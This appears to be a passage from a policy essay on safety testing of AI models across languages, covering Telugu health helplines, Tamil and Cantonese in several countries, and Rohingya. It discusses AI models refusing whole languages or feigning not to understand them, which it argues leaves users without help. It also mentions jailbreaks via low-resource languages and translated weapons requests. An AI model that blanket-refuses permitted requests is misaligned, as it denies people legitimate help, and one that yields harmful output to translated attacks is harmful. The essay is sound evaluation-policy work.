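Lucas and colleagues cite a rise in harmful answers from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages. The figure comes from a 2024 study of GPT-4, although their opening example names GPT-5 and cites the same study. It is a good reason to test other languages, but it doesn't show how current models behave. Lucas and colleagues call for other researchers to repeat the work in more languages.

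Their plan would also start with only about 20 widely used languages. To protect speakers of the others, the developer would have to run at least an inexpensive check in every language its model understands, including those it rarely answers in. Vij and colleagues report that in the ten-language joint exercise, one model apparently understood Cantonese but answered half the prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin.

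The minimum should combine two measures that Lucas and colleagues recommend. The attack success rate is the share of hostile prompts that get harmful output, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. A developer that blocked Telugu completely would have an attack success rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100%, so it couldn't meet the minimum by abandoning the language.

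A basic check in this many languages is affordable. If two graders each spend three minutes on each of 80 answers, grading takes eight hours per language. For 500 languages that is 4,000 hours, or $216,000 at $54 an hour, the highest rate RTP-LX paid its translators. Translation would add to the cost, and finding graders in all 500 languages would be much harder than paying them. The developer could start with automated grading, as long as it noted in the register that this evidence is weaker.

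There also has to be a rule for languages in which a model fails safety testing. Canada's institute, which graded the Telugu answers in the joint exercise, suggested that a model nobody has rigorously tested in Telugu should answer most Telugu prompts by saying it doesn't understand the language. That would be safer than giving a woman a nonsensical answer about her headache, but it would be more useful for the model to add warnings to ordinary answers and refer emergencies to a doctor, as long as it also refused dangerous requests.

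### The helpline under a layered split

Suppose a woman types *talanoppi*, Telugu for "headache", in Latin letters, says she is seeing spots, and the helpline tells her to rest. If the start-up's list of danger signs contains the word only in Telugu script, the start-up has to fix the list, and testing the model alone would not have found the fault. If the model misread the word, the start-up should add the Latin spelling to its list at once and report the problem to the developer. The developer can then check other common spellings and correct the model for every Telugu service.

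The Telugu test in the state's contract should catch both faults before launch. The developer would pay separately for the basic check of the model. The public body would recheck a sample of the developer's results and add similar questions to a shared Telugu test, so the next start-up wouldn't have to discover the same problem itself.

If a woman still came to harm, she shouldn't have to work out which company's software was at fault. India could copy Vietnam's rule for high-risk systems, which makes the organisation running the service pay first. The state would then pay first for harm involving a state-run helpline.

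### An open-weight model with no known deployer

A duty on deployers to test for safety would do almost nothing in some cases. Suppose a volunteer in a small town in Telangana downloads an open-weight model and uses it to answer pregnancy questions in a messaging group. The volunteer has never heard of safety evaluations, and neither the developer nor any official knows about the group.

Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The same reasoning applies to a developer that couldn't have foreseen this messaging group, because it can predict that people will ask health questions in languages the model understands. Its check before release should therefore cover some common medical emergencies as well as weapons.

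An AI safety institute could test the model too, publish a short Telugu test that the volunteer could run in an evening, and ask download sites to show the results for each language. None of this would catch an outdated leaflet that the volunteer had added, so some users would remain unprotected.

### Tamil, Cantonese and languages spoken in several countries

Tamil is an official language in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, in Sri Lanka and in Singapore, and many people in Malaysia speak it. A chatbot that tells a woman to call an ambulance has to give 108 in Tamil Nadu, 1990 in Sri Lanka and 995 in Singapore. If she asks how to find out the sex of her unborn baby, the right answer in Tamil Nadu is that clinics aren't allowed to tell her, while in Singapore the chatbot can say that a scan will usually show it. A single set of answers in Tamil would therefore be wrong for some Tamil speakers.

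The joint exercise had this problem with Cantonese. Canada's institute prepared the prompts in the Cantonese of Hong Kong, using traditional Chinese characters and local versions of celebrities' names, but graded the answers as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. The prompt about copying *The Waste Land* failed as a test because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired 50 years after T. S. Eliot's death.

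Hong Kong also protects a writer's work for 50 years after death, so applying its law would probably have made no difference. But the UK, which also has many Cantonese speakers, protects it for 70 years, and copying the whole poem there could infringe copyright until the end of 2035. The graders couldn't tell from the language of the prompt which country's law should apply.

A register should therefore have separate entries for Tamil in Sri Lanka and Tamil in Singapore. Peppin and colleagues make a similar point about French, saying that annotators may concentrate on France and neglect Québec or Senegal. Countries where Tamil is spoken can still share much of the work. Singapore could test requests about weapons in Tamil for all of them, while each country wrote its own questions about medicines, emergency services and law. The international network should name one lead tester for the shared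 part, because otherwise each government might wait for another to pay.

### A language no state protects

Speakers of Rohingya have no obvious government to turn to, because Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship and about a million live as refugees in Bangladesh. Even an official language can lose its testers. Peppin and colleagues report that 35 volunteers contributed Burmese data to Cohere's Aya project until civil war in Myanmar forced them to withdraw.

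Brooks explains that, on Miller's theory, a nation may have to help others even if it didn't cause their problem. So a member of the international network could take on a few languages that no government has claimed. Brooks also questions Miller's view that only nations should carry such responsibilities. A refugee organisation or a university abroad, for example, may find trusted Rohingya speakers more easily than a government could. Developers could pay into a common fund for these tests in proportion to their total sales.

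The public body also has to be careful about whose definition of harm it uses. A government that suppresses a minority might classify questions about the minority's history or rights as extremism, and a model that refused to answer them would then score well. Lucas and colleagues would let the affected community decide which requests are legitimate. This is a better rule, but community members can disagree, so a tester would need to consult more than the community's most powerful leaders.

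Some communities may not want outsiders to collect data in their language. Lucas and colleagues point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data, and recommend letting communities allow research while forbidding commercial use. A community could then keep its test questions, run the test itself and share only the scores. If it declined to take part, the developer should still use the software it already has to check translated weapons requests, since an attacker could use the same method.
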